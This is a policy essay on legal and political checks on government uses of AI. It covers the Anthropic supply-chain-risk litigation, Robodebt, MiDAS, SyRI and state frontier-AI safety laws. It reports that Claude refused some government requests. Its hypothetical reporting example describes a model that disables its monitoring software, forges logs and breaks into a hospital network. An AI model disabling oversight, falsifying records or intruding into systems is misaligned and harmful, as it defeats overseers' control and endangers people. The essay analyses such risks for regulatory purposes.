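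Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk on March 3, using two laws. One, from 2010, covers the Pentagon's national security systems. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, lets agencies exclude suppliers of risky information technology. The government had rarely used either law, and Lawfare found only one earlier use on the public record.

Suits under the 2018 law must go straight to the D.C. Circuit, so on March 9 Anthropic filed one case there and another before Lin in California. It argued that the government had punished it for its speech, denied it due process, exceeded its authority under both statutes and acted arbitrarily.

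### The government's position

The government mainly argued that elected officials and their appointees, not a supplier, must decide how the military uses its tools within the law. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. It argued that a company may decline the government's business but cannot become part of military systems and keep a private veto over lawful operations.

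The department also had worries about Claude itself. Anthropic trains its models to refuse some tasks, and Claude had refused requests from government users. During one overseas operation, an Anthropic executive asked a defense contractor about Claude's role, which officials took as a sign that the company might object mid-mission. The department also objected to what it described as a proposal that it call Anthropic in real time for exceptions to the limits. Officials could not inspect a model well enough to rule out hidden changes in a future version, so they had to trust the developer, and they said that after months of public criticism they no longer did. At the oral argument in May, the government's lawyer warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

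On the law, the government argued that refusing a contract term is not protected speech and that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had stayed silent. It said it would not have kept negotiating after Amodei's statement if it had wanted to punish speech. It also argued that judges should defer to military predictions about risk, and that canceling its own contracts would not have been enough because other contractors could still build Claude into the systems they supplied. The government considered it sufficient process that Anthropic could ask the department to reconsider afterwards. It said the civilian agencies were only choosing among optional software.

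Some of this is persuasive. A commander should not have to wonder whether a program will work during an attack, and the point about subcontractors explains why the department might want to do more than cancel a contract. But these arguments cannot justify Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic, which would have stopped a company that makes army boots from using Claude for its payroll. The government conceded that no statute allowed the ban.

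### Two courts reach opposite results

Lin blocked all the government's actions before her on March 26, 17 days after Anthropic sued. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation made under the 2018 law, but agreed to hear the case quickly. It weighed what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military purchasing during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

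Lin's final ruling on August 27 mostly favored Anthropic. On September 25, the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| Issue | Lin, under the 2010 law | D.C. Circuit majority, under the 2018 law |
|---|---|---|
| Whose sabotage the law covers | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Evidence of a risk | None that Anthropic would secretly sabotage its models | Ample, given Claude's refusals and the dispute over a military operation |
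| Free speech | The government retaliated for public criticism | The department acted on a refused contract term |
| Due process | Anthropic should have had notice first | Prompt notice and a chance to respond afterwards were enough |
| Result | Designation and government-wide ban blocked | Exclusion from the department's supply chain stands |

The statutes' different wording explains part of the split. A stubborn American supplier fits "any person" more easily than "an adversary", and the 2018 law also covers someone who might "otherwise manipulate" a product. Before the second ruling, the government told the D.C. Circuit that the designations were separate agency actions, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). But the wording cannot explain the disagreement over speech, since the First Amendment is the same in both cases.

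The judges also read the facts differently. Lin noted that a refusal the government often cited came when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model, and that Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix it. She also found it undisputed that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the military had installed it. The government had warned in March that the company might do so during an operation, but it later dropped that point and relied on the risk of a tampered update. The D.C. Circuit majority found that risk sufficient. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it from performing tasks the department considered necessary (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

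Trump appointed both judges in the majority, Katsas and Neomi Rao, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Biden appointed Lin, but George H. W. Bush appointed Karen LeCraft Henderson, the dissenter in Washington, so the judges did not divide strictly by party.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, warning that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's records describe different threats. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed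 panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The petition was pending in mid-November.

According to *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (Wilczynski, Farrell and Hefter, 2026), the government's appeal against Lin's March injunction was also still pending in October. For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and keep it out of defense work, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other business.

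### The June export-control directive

Both lawsuits were under way in June 2026 when the Commerce Department's export-control directive took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market. *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report, calls the directive unexplained. The department lifted it by the end of the month, after Lutnick said he was satisfied with Anthropic's safety plans.

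An executive with few legal constraints can therefore restrict AI as easily as release it. People who worry about powerful models might welcome the June directive, and it may have led Anthropic to improve its safety plans. But the government did not publish a test result or a standard that the models had failed, so outsiders cannot tell whether the models were dangerous in early June or safe by July, or whether the administration would treat a company it liked the same way.

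Anthropic would have had more trouble challenging this order than the Pentagon's designation. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export-control decisions from review under the APA, so the company could not have made the usual argument that the order was arbitrary. It could still have raised constitutional claims, but the restriction ended within weeks, probably before any court could have reached a final ruling.

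### What the courts reached, and who could not sue

The California case was an effective check on the executive. It made the government produce its records, which showed that the whole justification for the designation was a four-page memorandum written after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. The official who wrote it had been negotiating the contract with Anthropic, although the department's rules assign such risk assessments to its intelligence office. Two days after writing that the company was a hostile threat, the same official emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

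Lin also enforced a reporting rule that Congress had not enforced. The 2010 law requires the secretary to tell congressional committees which milder measures the department considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent the committees six identical letters without that explanation, and they did not ask for it. Lin treated the omission as one reason the designation was illegal. A duty to report to Congress can matter even when the majority in Congress does not care, if the law also lets an injured person go to court.

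*CASA* did not hinder Anthropic, because the company was the policy's only target and an injunction protecting it stopped the whole policy. Lin noted in August that the government had complied with her first injunction for more than five months.

The judge treated Hegseth's post on X as a final agency action because it plainly announced an immediate ban. But she rejected one of Anthropic's APA claims against five agencies, including Veterans Affairs and NASA, because the records did not show that their steps to cut off Claude were final. Those agencies still lost on the speech and due process claims. A plaintiff without a constitutional claim might have no case against an agency that quietly disables a product or keeps calling its decision temporary.

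Some of the courts' help came too late. A month passed between Trump's post and the first injunction, and one Anthropic partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. In early March the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude, and that deadline passed on September 1, more than three weeks before the D.C. Circuit ruled. If the full court eventually sides with Anthropic, the company may regain the right to compete for work that others have already taken over.

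The courts never decided whether the military may use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Lin said the department was free to choose another supplier, and it can sign contracts with companies that accept "all lawful uses". The people the government might watch with such systems were not parties to either case. If they sued, they would face the same problem as the plaintiffs in *Clapper*, since they could rarely prove that the government had used AI on them. Civil liberties groups, former military officers and employees of OpenAI and Google could only file briefs supporting Anthropic.

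Anthropic could sue because it stood to lose billions of dollars in revenue. If it had accepted the Pentagon's terms in February, the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons would have disappeared from its contract, and probably nobody would have had standing to object.

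## Three automated benefit systems and who stopped them

Anthropic could afford to sue and knew exactly what the government had done to it. People wrongly accused by a benefits agency usually have little money and may not know that software produced the accusation. Three automated benefit systems ran for years under governments that mostly controlled their legislatures. Australia used Robodebt to demand repayments from welfare recipients, Michigan used MiDAS to accuse unemployed people of fraud, and the Netherlands used SyRI to select residents for fraud investigations. As far as outsiders know, all three applied fairly simple rules and were much cruder than today's AI.

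Only Michigan had unified government in the American sense, with a Republican governor, Rick Snyder, and Republican majorities in both chambers. In Australia and the Netherlands, a cabinet needs the support of the lower house to stay in office, so the two seldom clash. Legislators who rebel against their own cabinet can bring it down, whereas a member of Congress can oppose a president of the same party without ending the presidency. But a cabinet may still lack a majority in the upper house. Australia's governing Coalition never controlled the Senate while Robodebt ran, and it also lacked a lower-house majority for some months before the 2019 election. Dutch coalition cabinets had a majority in the lower house for most of the time SyRI existed, but did not always have one in the upper house.

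### How Robodebt created a debt

Australians on unemployment benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and the law bases each payment on that fortnight's earnings. The tax office's records show what each employer paid a person over a year. Robodebt's software divided the annual figure by 26 and compared the result with what the person had reported.

Under a simplified version of the rules, a benefit pays $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of earnings above $100. A casual worker has no work for the first 13 fortnights of the year, truthfully reports zero earnings and receives the $500 she is legally entitled to each time. She then finds work at $2,000 a fortnight, stops claiming and earns $26,000 by the end of the year.

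The software divides the $26,000 evenly across the year, so it treats her as having earned $1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she had no work. On that income her benefit would have fallen by $450, to $50. The software therefore calculates an overpayment of $450 in each of 13 fortnights, or $5,850 in total, although she owes nothing. Someone who earned $1,000 in all 26 fortnights would have the same tax record, and for that person the calculation would be right.

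The department then asked recipients to explain the discrepancy. If they could not, it declared a debt and could take the money from their tax refunds, later benefits or bank accounts. The scheme reached back to the 2010–11 tax year, so some people needed payslips more than five years old, perhaps from employers that had closed.

In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), Justice Jonathan Beach of the Federal Court of Australia put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion at least, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government collected about A$751 million of this from 381,000 of them. The government had expected the scheme to save A$4.7 billion, but it saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million to run, according to AAP's *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down*.

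### The legal advice that cabinet did not see

The first known warning came in late 2014, before the scheme began. Lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which required officials to use actual fortnightly income. In February 2015 the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits and wanted the scheme, told ministers in writing that the scheme would need new legislation. By March the proposal for cabinet no longer mentioned averaging and stated that no legislation was necessary. A cabinet committee approved it on March 25.

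Two inquiries disagreed about who was to blame for the change. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023, concluded that Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the legal position had reversed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) cleared him of corruption and found that he had reasonably relied on his department, since the scheme was one of 51 proposals in his portfolio's budget submission. But it found that Mark Withnell, a manager in Human Services, had corruptly misled Social Services officials by telling them that the scheme would not use averaging.

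The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that some other officials honestly believed the scheme was legal. Staff had long used averaging as a last resort when they checked cases by hand, and these officials saw no difference in principle in automating it.

The missing sentence about legislation also meant that the Senate never voted on the scheme, because the proposal said that no law was needed. If cabinet had known that averaging required a new law, the government would have had to get a bill through the Senate, which it did not control, and senators could have demanded the legal advice before voting.

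### Why the ombudsman, the tribunal and the Senate did not stop it

By the end of 2016 recipients and journalists were publicly questioning the scheme's accuracy, and some suggested it was illegal. The department paused the scheme in January 2017 to fix problems with how it treated recipients. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry that month.

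Social Services officials met the ombudsman's staff on January 16 and did not mention the 2014 advice. In February, the ombudsman's office asked for any legal advice, and the department eventually sent the 2014 document with a new opinion that supported averaging. The department falsely said that the scheme had changed since 2014. The royal commission found that the new opinion was wrong and that its author had been under pressure. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary of the department, had corruptly misled the ombudsman.

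The ombudsman's office also made mistakes. Louise Macleod, who worked on the investigation, had concerns about averaging but could not persuade the acting ombudsman, Richard Glenn, to include them in the report, according to The Canberra Times' *Department misled independent watchdog on robodebt*. Glenn did not seek outside legal advice. The April 2017 report criticized parts of the scheme but did not say that averaging was illegal, and the royal commission concluded that the report gave the scheme a "veneer of legitimacy" (The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*). The report was so unclear that, nine years later, the anti-corruption commission summarized it as finding that the scheme complied with the law.

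The scheme resumed, and ministers could now cite an independent review in its favor, so the ombudsman's inquiry may have prolonged Robodebt. An auditor who receives misleading documents may end up vouching for the program. When auditors cannot get the key documents at all, they can at least publish that fact, as the Homeland Security inspector general did.

The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed individual benefit decisions, repeatedly rejected income averaging as proof of a debt. But each ruling settled only one person's case, and the tribunal did not routinely publish its first-level decisions on benefits. The department could accept a loss, cancel that debt and go on averaging everyone else's income, much as an American agency might after *Trump v. CASA*.

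In June 2017 a Senate committee with a non-government majority recommended suspending the scheme until the department made it fair. Government senators dissented. The committee could take and publish evidence but could not order the department to stop, and the government kept the scheme running. A second Senate inquiry began in 2019 and was still under way when the scheme ended. These inquiries kept the scheme in the news, which may have helped lawyers find clients.

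The royal commission's report found "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the Robodebt scheme's lack of a legal basis, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). It also named four checks that had not hindered the scheme: the ombudsman, the tribunal, the information commissioner and the office that coordinates the government's legal work.

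### The Amato case

In early 2019, Madeleine Masterton, a benefit recipient represented by the publicly funded Victoria Legal Aid, challenged her debt in the Federal Court. The department recalculated what she owed, dropped the debt and argued that the court had nothing left to decide. The royal commission found that a former head of the department had handled parts of the case in ways "designed to avoid public and political scrutiny" (InQueensland's *Gross betrayal, dishonesty and collusion* (2023)).

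Victoria Legal Aid brought a second case in mid-2019 for Deanna Amato. She challenged the debt and claimed interest on her tax refund, which the department had already taken. The government could not easily avoid a ruling by wiping the debt, because the claim for interest would remain.

In September 2019, with the case pending, the government's senior legal adviser, the solicitor-general, told it that aspects of averaging were unlawful. In mid-November the government announced that it would stop raising debts from averaged income alone. On November 27 the court declared, with the government's consent, that Amato's debt was invalid because averaged income could not prove that she owed it.

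That reasoning applied to everyone in Amato's position, and it was public, unlike most of the tribunal's decisions. Other recipients could cite it in the class action that had started eight days earlier. The tribunal had reached the same conclusion many times, but the department had been able to limit the effect of each loss to one person's case.

Amato's case took about half a year, but it ended nearly five years after the first legal warning. Most of the delay was the time it took for someone with a suitable claim, a lawyer and enough information to reach a court that could bind the government. Three Coalition prime ministers held office in that time, and the scheme continued through each handover.

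### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency replaced a 30-year-old mainframe with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. The system could automatically determine that a claimant had committed fraud. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) places the false accusations between October 2013 and August 2015.

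A federal appeals court described how MiDAS worked in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), taking the claimants' allegations as true for that stage of the case. MiDAS compared claimants' reports with their employers' records, and sometimes spread a person's earnings evenly over three months, much as Robodebt did over a year. If it found a discrepancy, it sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person no longer checked. It could treat a missing reply as evidence of fraud. Claimants then had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times that amount, and the state could seize wages and tax refunds.

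An agency review that became public in December 2016 found that 93% of the computer-decided fraud findings it examined were wrong, according to the Associated Press (2017). When the agency finished reviewing its cases in August 2017, it had found that 85% of the 40,195 findings made by the computer alone were wrong, as were 44% of the 22,589 in which staff had taken some part.

Journalists have often confused the 93% with a figure from the state auditor, who found that fraud findings were upheld in only 8% of appeals. The appeals figure covers only people who contested the decision, and they may have had stronger cases than those who did not. In April 2016, the auditor reported that many people had missed the deadline to appeal because the agency had not properly told them about the accusation.

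### The auditor and the lawsuits in Michigan

Michigan's auditor general works for the legislature, as GAO works for Congress, and could therefore criticize the governor's agency without the governor's permission. The Republican majority did not stop the criticism. A January 2017 audit was at least the fifth critical one of the agency since 2011, the Associated Press reported. The auditor's February 2016 review of MiDAS showed that the backlog of appeals had risen to more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). The agency said it generally agreed with the findings.

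But the automatic findings had ended about six months before that report came out. In April 2015 the United Auto Workers union and several claimants sued the agency in federal court, arguing that it denied people due process. In August the agency stopped letting the computer decide fraud alone, and in the fall it said employees would double-check the system's findings. Local television reporters were also covering the story, and the auditors were already at work. Any of these pressures could have prompted the change, so it can't be credited to the lawsuit or the audit alone.

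The federal suit produced more certain results in early 2017, when the agency settled. It agreed to review the old fraud findings and to stop letting software make new ones without human control. The review mattered to thousands who had not appealed, because ending the automatic findings did not help people the system had already accused.

The legislature could have stopped MiDAS from the start, but it had a financial reason not to. Penalties from fraud cases went into a state fund, and Boing Boing (2016) reported that the Republican legislature used money from the fund to balance the budget. By the end of 2017, the same legislature had helped fix the problem by lowering the penalties and barring the agency from finding fraud solely because a computer had flagged a discrepancy. An employee now has to examine the facts first. So one-party control did not prevent reform in Michigan, but the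 law passed roughly two years after the agency had dropped the practice.

### How SyRI scored residents

SyRI, short for *Systeem Risico Indicatie* or "system for risk indication," linked government records to find people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Dutch law authorized it from 2014. The Hague District Court described how it worked in *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020):

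1. Two or more public bodies, such as a city and the tax authority, asked the social affairs minister to run a project, usually on one neighborhood.
2. They supplied data from up to 17 categories, including work, housing, debts, education and health insurance.
3. A processing agency replaced names and addresses with codes, linked the records and ran them through a risk model. Each warning sign earned points, and a total above a set threshold counted as a potential hit.
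4. The agency restored the identities of the hits, and analysts in the ministry's inspectorate decided which ones deserved investigation.
5. The minister sent a risk report on each of these people to the bodies that had requested the project, and could keep it on a register for up to two years.

One warning sign might be two people who claimed benefits from separate addresses but seemed to live together. A risk report alone did not take away anyone's benefits, since investigators still had to check the facts. But the government did not automatically tell people that it had analyzed their data or written a report about them.

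The Council of State, which advises the Dutch government on legislation, had objected in 2014 that hardly any kind of personal data fell outside the list. The council's advice is not binding, and the government went ahead.

### Why Dutch groups could sue

Civil society groups took the state to court in March 2018. Dutch law lets a foundation or association sue to protect other people's interests if its articles state that purpose and it pursues that purpose in practice. The Hague District Court accepted four organizations on this basis: a human rights lawyers' group, a civil rights platform, the foundation Privacy First and a body representing independent psychotherapists and their patients. The first three could sue in the general interest, without naming anyone SyRI had harmed.

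The court rejected two individual claimants, both writers, because they could not show that SyRI had processed their data. They had the same problem as the American plaintiffs in *Clapper*, who could not prove that a secret program had reached them. If Dutch law had allowed only individuals to sue, the case might have ended there. Dutch law also lets some groups sue, but the court turned away a national council of benefit recipients because it was not a legal entity.

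The groups relied on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. Dutch judges may not strike down an act of parliament for violating the Dutch constitution, but they must refuse to apply one that conflicts with a binding treaty. The convention therefore let the court overrule a law that parliament had passed.

The state argued that fraud cost hundreds of millions of euros a year and undermined public support for the welfare system. It described SyRI's model as a simple decision tree that compared existing facts, and said that publishing the warning signs would help people evade detection. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate reason to use new technology and did not require proof that SyRI caught much fraud.

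But the judges could not check the state's description of the model because the state had not shown it to them. They also saw a risk that profiles drawing on so much data would be biased against poor people and immigrants, and they could not tell whether the safeguards addressed that risk. Officials had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts, but the court did not consider that unlawful in itself. No independent body reviewed a whole project before it began. On February 5, 2020, the court held that the law lacked adequate safeguards and declared the provisions on SyRI not binding for the four groups and the people they represent.

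Secrecy helped the US government in *Clapper* but hurt the Dutch government in The Hague, where the state had to justify interfering with privacy and could not do so without revealing how its system worked.

In its SyRI judgment, the court refused to order the state to publish the model or destroy the data, and it left in place the wider law that lets agencies share records. According to Privacy First, the government did not appeal, and Rotterdam and several other municipalities had already stopped using SyRI in 2019 under pressure from the lawsuit. As users of the system, these municipalities could withdraw without waiting for the minister or the court.

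### From first warning to halt

| | Robodebt | MiDAS fraud findings | SyRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First clear warning | Late 2014, from government lawyers | No agreed date; federal lawsuit in April 2015 | 2014, from the Council of State |
| Halt | November 2019 | August 2015 | February 2020 |
| Time between them | About 5 years | 4 months from the lawsuit; 22 months from launch | More than 5 years |
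| Who could stop it | Ministers, parliament or the Federal Court | The agency, governor, legislature or courts | The minister, parliament or courts; cities could withdraw |
| Compensation | Refunds, $112 million, then up to $475 million | Refunds of about $21 million, then $20 million | None; legal costs only |

MiDAS has the shortest interval partly because its first warning is the hardest to put a date on. Claimants and their lawyers complained before the federal lawsuit, but about individual disputes, whereas the Australian and Dutch warnings were written legal opinions about the whole system. Measured from launch instead, MiDAS's automatic findings lasted less than half as long as Robodebt.

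The Australian and Dutch governments each received an early warning from their own advisers and could ignore it. The groups could use the Dutch warning in court, but Australian recipients could not cite the 2014 advice because they did not know it existed.

### Compensation and reforms since

Most Robodebt victims got their money back after the government announced refunds in 2020. A 2021 settlement added $112 million, including legal costs. The Labor government set up the royal commission in August 2022, three months after it won power. The commission released thousands of documents, many of which the recipients' lawyers had never seen. These gave recipients grounds for a new claim, misfeasance in public office. That claim requires proof that particular officials knew they were acting unlawfully, or did not care whether they were, and were at least reckless about the harm. The original lawsuit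 had alleged that the government knew it was breaking the law, but only in support of claims for negligence and unjust enrichment.

In June 2026 Beach approved a second settlement of up to $548.5 million. Up to $475 million is compensation, from which a company that helped fund the litigation takes $35 million. The rest of the $548.5 million covers legal and administrative costs. People who paid an unlawful debt can choose a fixed payment of $1,750, or seek more by documenting their losses, including up to $50,000 for psychiatric illness. For the first time, people who became mentally ill after a relative's death can also claim, if a Robodebt contributed to the death. The Federal Court of Australia expects the fixed payments to be complete by February 2027 and the individual ones by July 2028.

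The New Daily (2026) puts the total cost to the government above $2.4 billion. Taxpayers bear that cost, while the two officials found corrupt have retired and will not be prosecuted, because their key admissions are inadmissible in a criminal trial. The Coalition had already ended Robodebt before it lost office, but the change of government greatly affected how much the victims learned and received.

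Australia has also tried to fix the checks that failed. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that budget proposals include any legal advice on whether they need legislation, and that officials have a statutory duty to help the ombudsman's investigations. The prime minister's department told the anti-corruption commission in February 2026 that the government had carried out both. These reforms would make it harder to repeat what happened in 2015 and 2017, although an official willing to mislead an ombudsman might also ignore a duty to help one. The royal commission also asked the government to consider creating a body to audit automated decisions for fairness and technical errors.

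In Michigan, a separate class action in the state's courts took seven years to produce any money. The state argued that people could not sue it for damages when it violated the state constitution. The Michigan Supreme Court rejected that argument 4–3 in July 2022, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement in October. The software stayed in use for many years after the automatic fraud findings ended. In December 2023 the agency, by then under a Democratic governor, was still planning to replace what it called an "antiquated Snyder-era technology system" (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues* (2023)).

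The Dutch groups had not asked for damages, so the state paid only €3,250.51 toward their legal costs. Parliament has since passed a broader law on data sharing between agencies that fight crime and fraud. Critics nicknamed it "Super SyRI," and it took effect in March 2025. Organizations can still challenge such a law without an injured individual, but since 2020 they have had to meet stricter rules on their governance and on how well they represent the people they sue for.

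## State AI laws as a check on federal inaction

State officials do not answer to the president. California, New York and Illinois have used this independence to regulate the developers of the most powerful AI models, which Congress has not done. Their laws require these companies to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but none of the three lets a state keep an unsafe model off the market. State governments are also not inherently more careful with software than national ones, and MiDAS was a state failure.

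### Why a president cannot give a state orders

Voters in all three states elect both the governor and the attorney general. The Supreme Court has also barred the federal government from ordering state officials to carry out federal policy. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), it struck down a federal requirement that local police check the backgrounds of gun buyers. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), it struck down a federal law that kept states from legalizing sports betting, because Congress may regulate people and companies but may not tell a state legislature which laws to pass. A federal official who wants to block a state AI law therefore needs either a valid federal law that overrides it or a court ruling that the state law is unconstitutional.

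State officials have used this independence against presidents of both parties. Phil Weiser, the Democratic attorney general of Colorado, filed or joined 80 lawsuits against the Trump administration between January 2025 and September 2026, according to his office's *Defending Colorado*. Ken Paxton, the Republican attorney general of Texas, sued the Biden administration more than 100 times.

### Three laws from one template

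California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act reached its final form in March 2026, and Illinois's SB 315 became law that July. All three apply to a *frontier developer*, a company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Most duties apply only to a *large* frontier developer, which together with its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

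The laws mainly address *catastrophic risk*, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will help cause a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control. A faulty benefits algorithm like Robodebt would fall outside all three laws.

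The table draws on California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), New York's *S. 8828* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Frontier developers, with most duties for large ones | Same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same as California |
| Main duties | Safety framework, report on each new model, regular summaries of risks from internal use, whistleblower protection | Same, except whistleblower protection; also a disclosure statement and fees | Same as California; also a disclosure statement, fees and a yearly independent audit |
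| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Who can sue for penalties | Attorney general only | Attorney general only | Attorney general only |
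| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit a year later |
| What the company publishes | Framework and model reports, with redactions | Same | Same, plus the redacted audit |
| Yearly anonymized summary of incidents | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | From January 2029 |

A *safety framework* is a company's description of how it measures dangerous capabilities, decides whether to release a model and protects the model from theft. The company must follow its framework, and the attorney general can seek a fine if it does not. This makes a voluntary promise legally binding, but the duty is weak if the company promises little. The company can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

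The fines apply only to large developers, so a smaller company that has trained a frontier model must report incidents but faces no fine under any of the three laws if it doesn't. The computing threshold leaves another gap, because an efficiently trained model could be dangerous and still fall below it. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to these definitions every year from January 2027.

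### One incident and its deadlines

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday, February 1, 2027, engineers at a large developer discover that one of their frontier models has disabled the software that monitors it and forged the logs. They were not running a test designed to provoke this behavior. The model had access to tools for serious cyberattacks, so the engineers conclude that the risk of a catastrophe has materially increased. That makes this a *critical safety incident* under all three laws, although nobody has been hurt. The company operates the model in all three states and must send these reports:

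- To New York's new office, by 9 a.m. on Thursday, February 4.
- To Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general, by the same time.
- To California's Office of Emergency Services, by Tuesday, February 16.

On Tuesday, February 2, at 2 p.m., the engineers find that the model has broken into a hospital's network and could shut down its ventilators. Because people might die, all three laws require the company to warn an appropriate authority, such as the police or the FBI, within 24 hours.

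The public might not learn of the incident for almost a year, because the reports are exempt from public records requests. It would first appear in an anonymized summary, due in California and New York in January 2028 and in Illinois a year later. State officials may share a report with other parts of government before then. They could also investigate whether the company had followed its framework, but these laws do not let them order it to switch the model off.

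If the company missed all three state deadlines, its fines for a first violation would total at most $3 million. That is 0.6% of yearly revenue for a company just large enough to face them. If people found out, the damage to its reputation would probably worry the company more than the fines.

The president could not order California, Illinois or New York to suppress the report. But each law lets the state accept an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of its own. If California or Illinois did so, a company would have to report only to a federal office run by the president's appointees. New York's law avoids this by requiring the company to send the state a copy at the same time.

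### Who sees the Illinois audit

From January 1, 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a significant step beyond the California and New York laws. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result.

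The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of documents the company has published. The company can require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. The auditor's report must describe any material failure to comply, assess the company's internal controls and disclose conflicts of interest.

The full report goes to the company, which must keep it while the model is in use and for five years afterward. Within 30 days, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. State officials can ask to see the report, but the company may redact that version too. To read the redacted parts, officials would probably have to sue and demand the original as evidence.

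Even so, the public gets more from this arrangement than from the voluntary auditors under the White House accord, who have no duty to publish. Its main limitation is that the auditor checks whether the company has met the law's requirements, including the duty to follow its own framework, but does not have to test whether the model is safe. The law also sets no deadline for the audit, so the first report might not appear until well after January 2028.

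### Enforcement so far

The New York and Illinois laws do not take effect until January 2027, so nobody could have broken them yet. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, but there is little public evidence of how the state enforces it. Outsiders cannot count the incident reports, and the first yearly summary is not due until January 2027.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI said it had complied with the law. The group could not take its accusation to court, because only California's attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53. If the attorney general is reluctant to confront a major employer, nobody else can seek those penalties.

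State attorneys general can also use older laws. In 2024 Paxton's office investigated Pieces Technologies, which sells AI software to hospitals, for allegedly exaggerating how accurate its products were. The company denied wrongdoing but agreed to tell customers more about the software's limits.

### Attempts to override the states

In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed it on July 1 by 99 votes to 1. Republicans controlled both chambers and the administration supported the moratorium, but many Republican governors and attorneys general wanted to keep their own states' laws. An attempt to add preemption to the annual defense bill failed that December.

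A compliant legislature threatens state AI laws less than it threatened the testing center, because states keep their powers when Congress does not act.

Trump then tried to do more without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), on December 11, 2025. According to AGORA's *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, ordered a review of those laws, restricted states' access to some federal money, including broadband funds, and called for a federal framework to preempt state AI laws.

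In August 2026 the Justice Department backed xAI's challenge to a narrower kind of state law, Minnesota's ban on "nudify" tools, which make fake nude images of real people. Constantin (2026) reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* that a federal judge was considering whether to block the ban. The department formed another AI task force in November, but its job is to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*).

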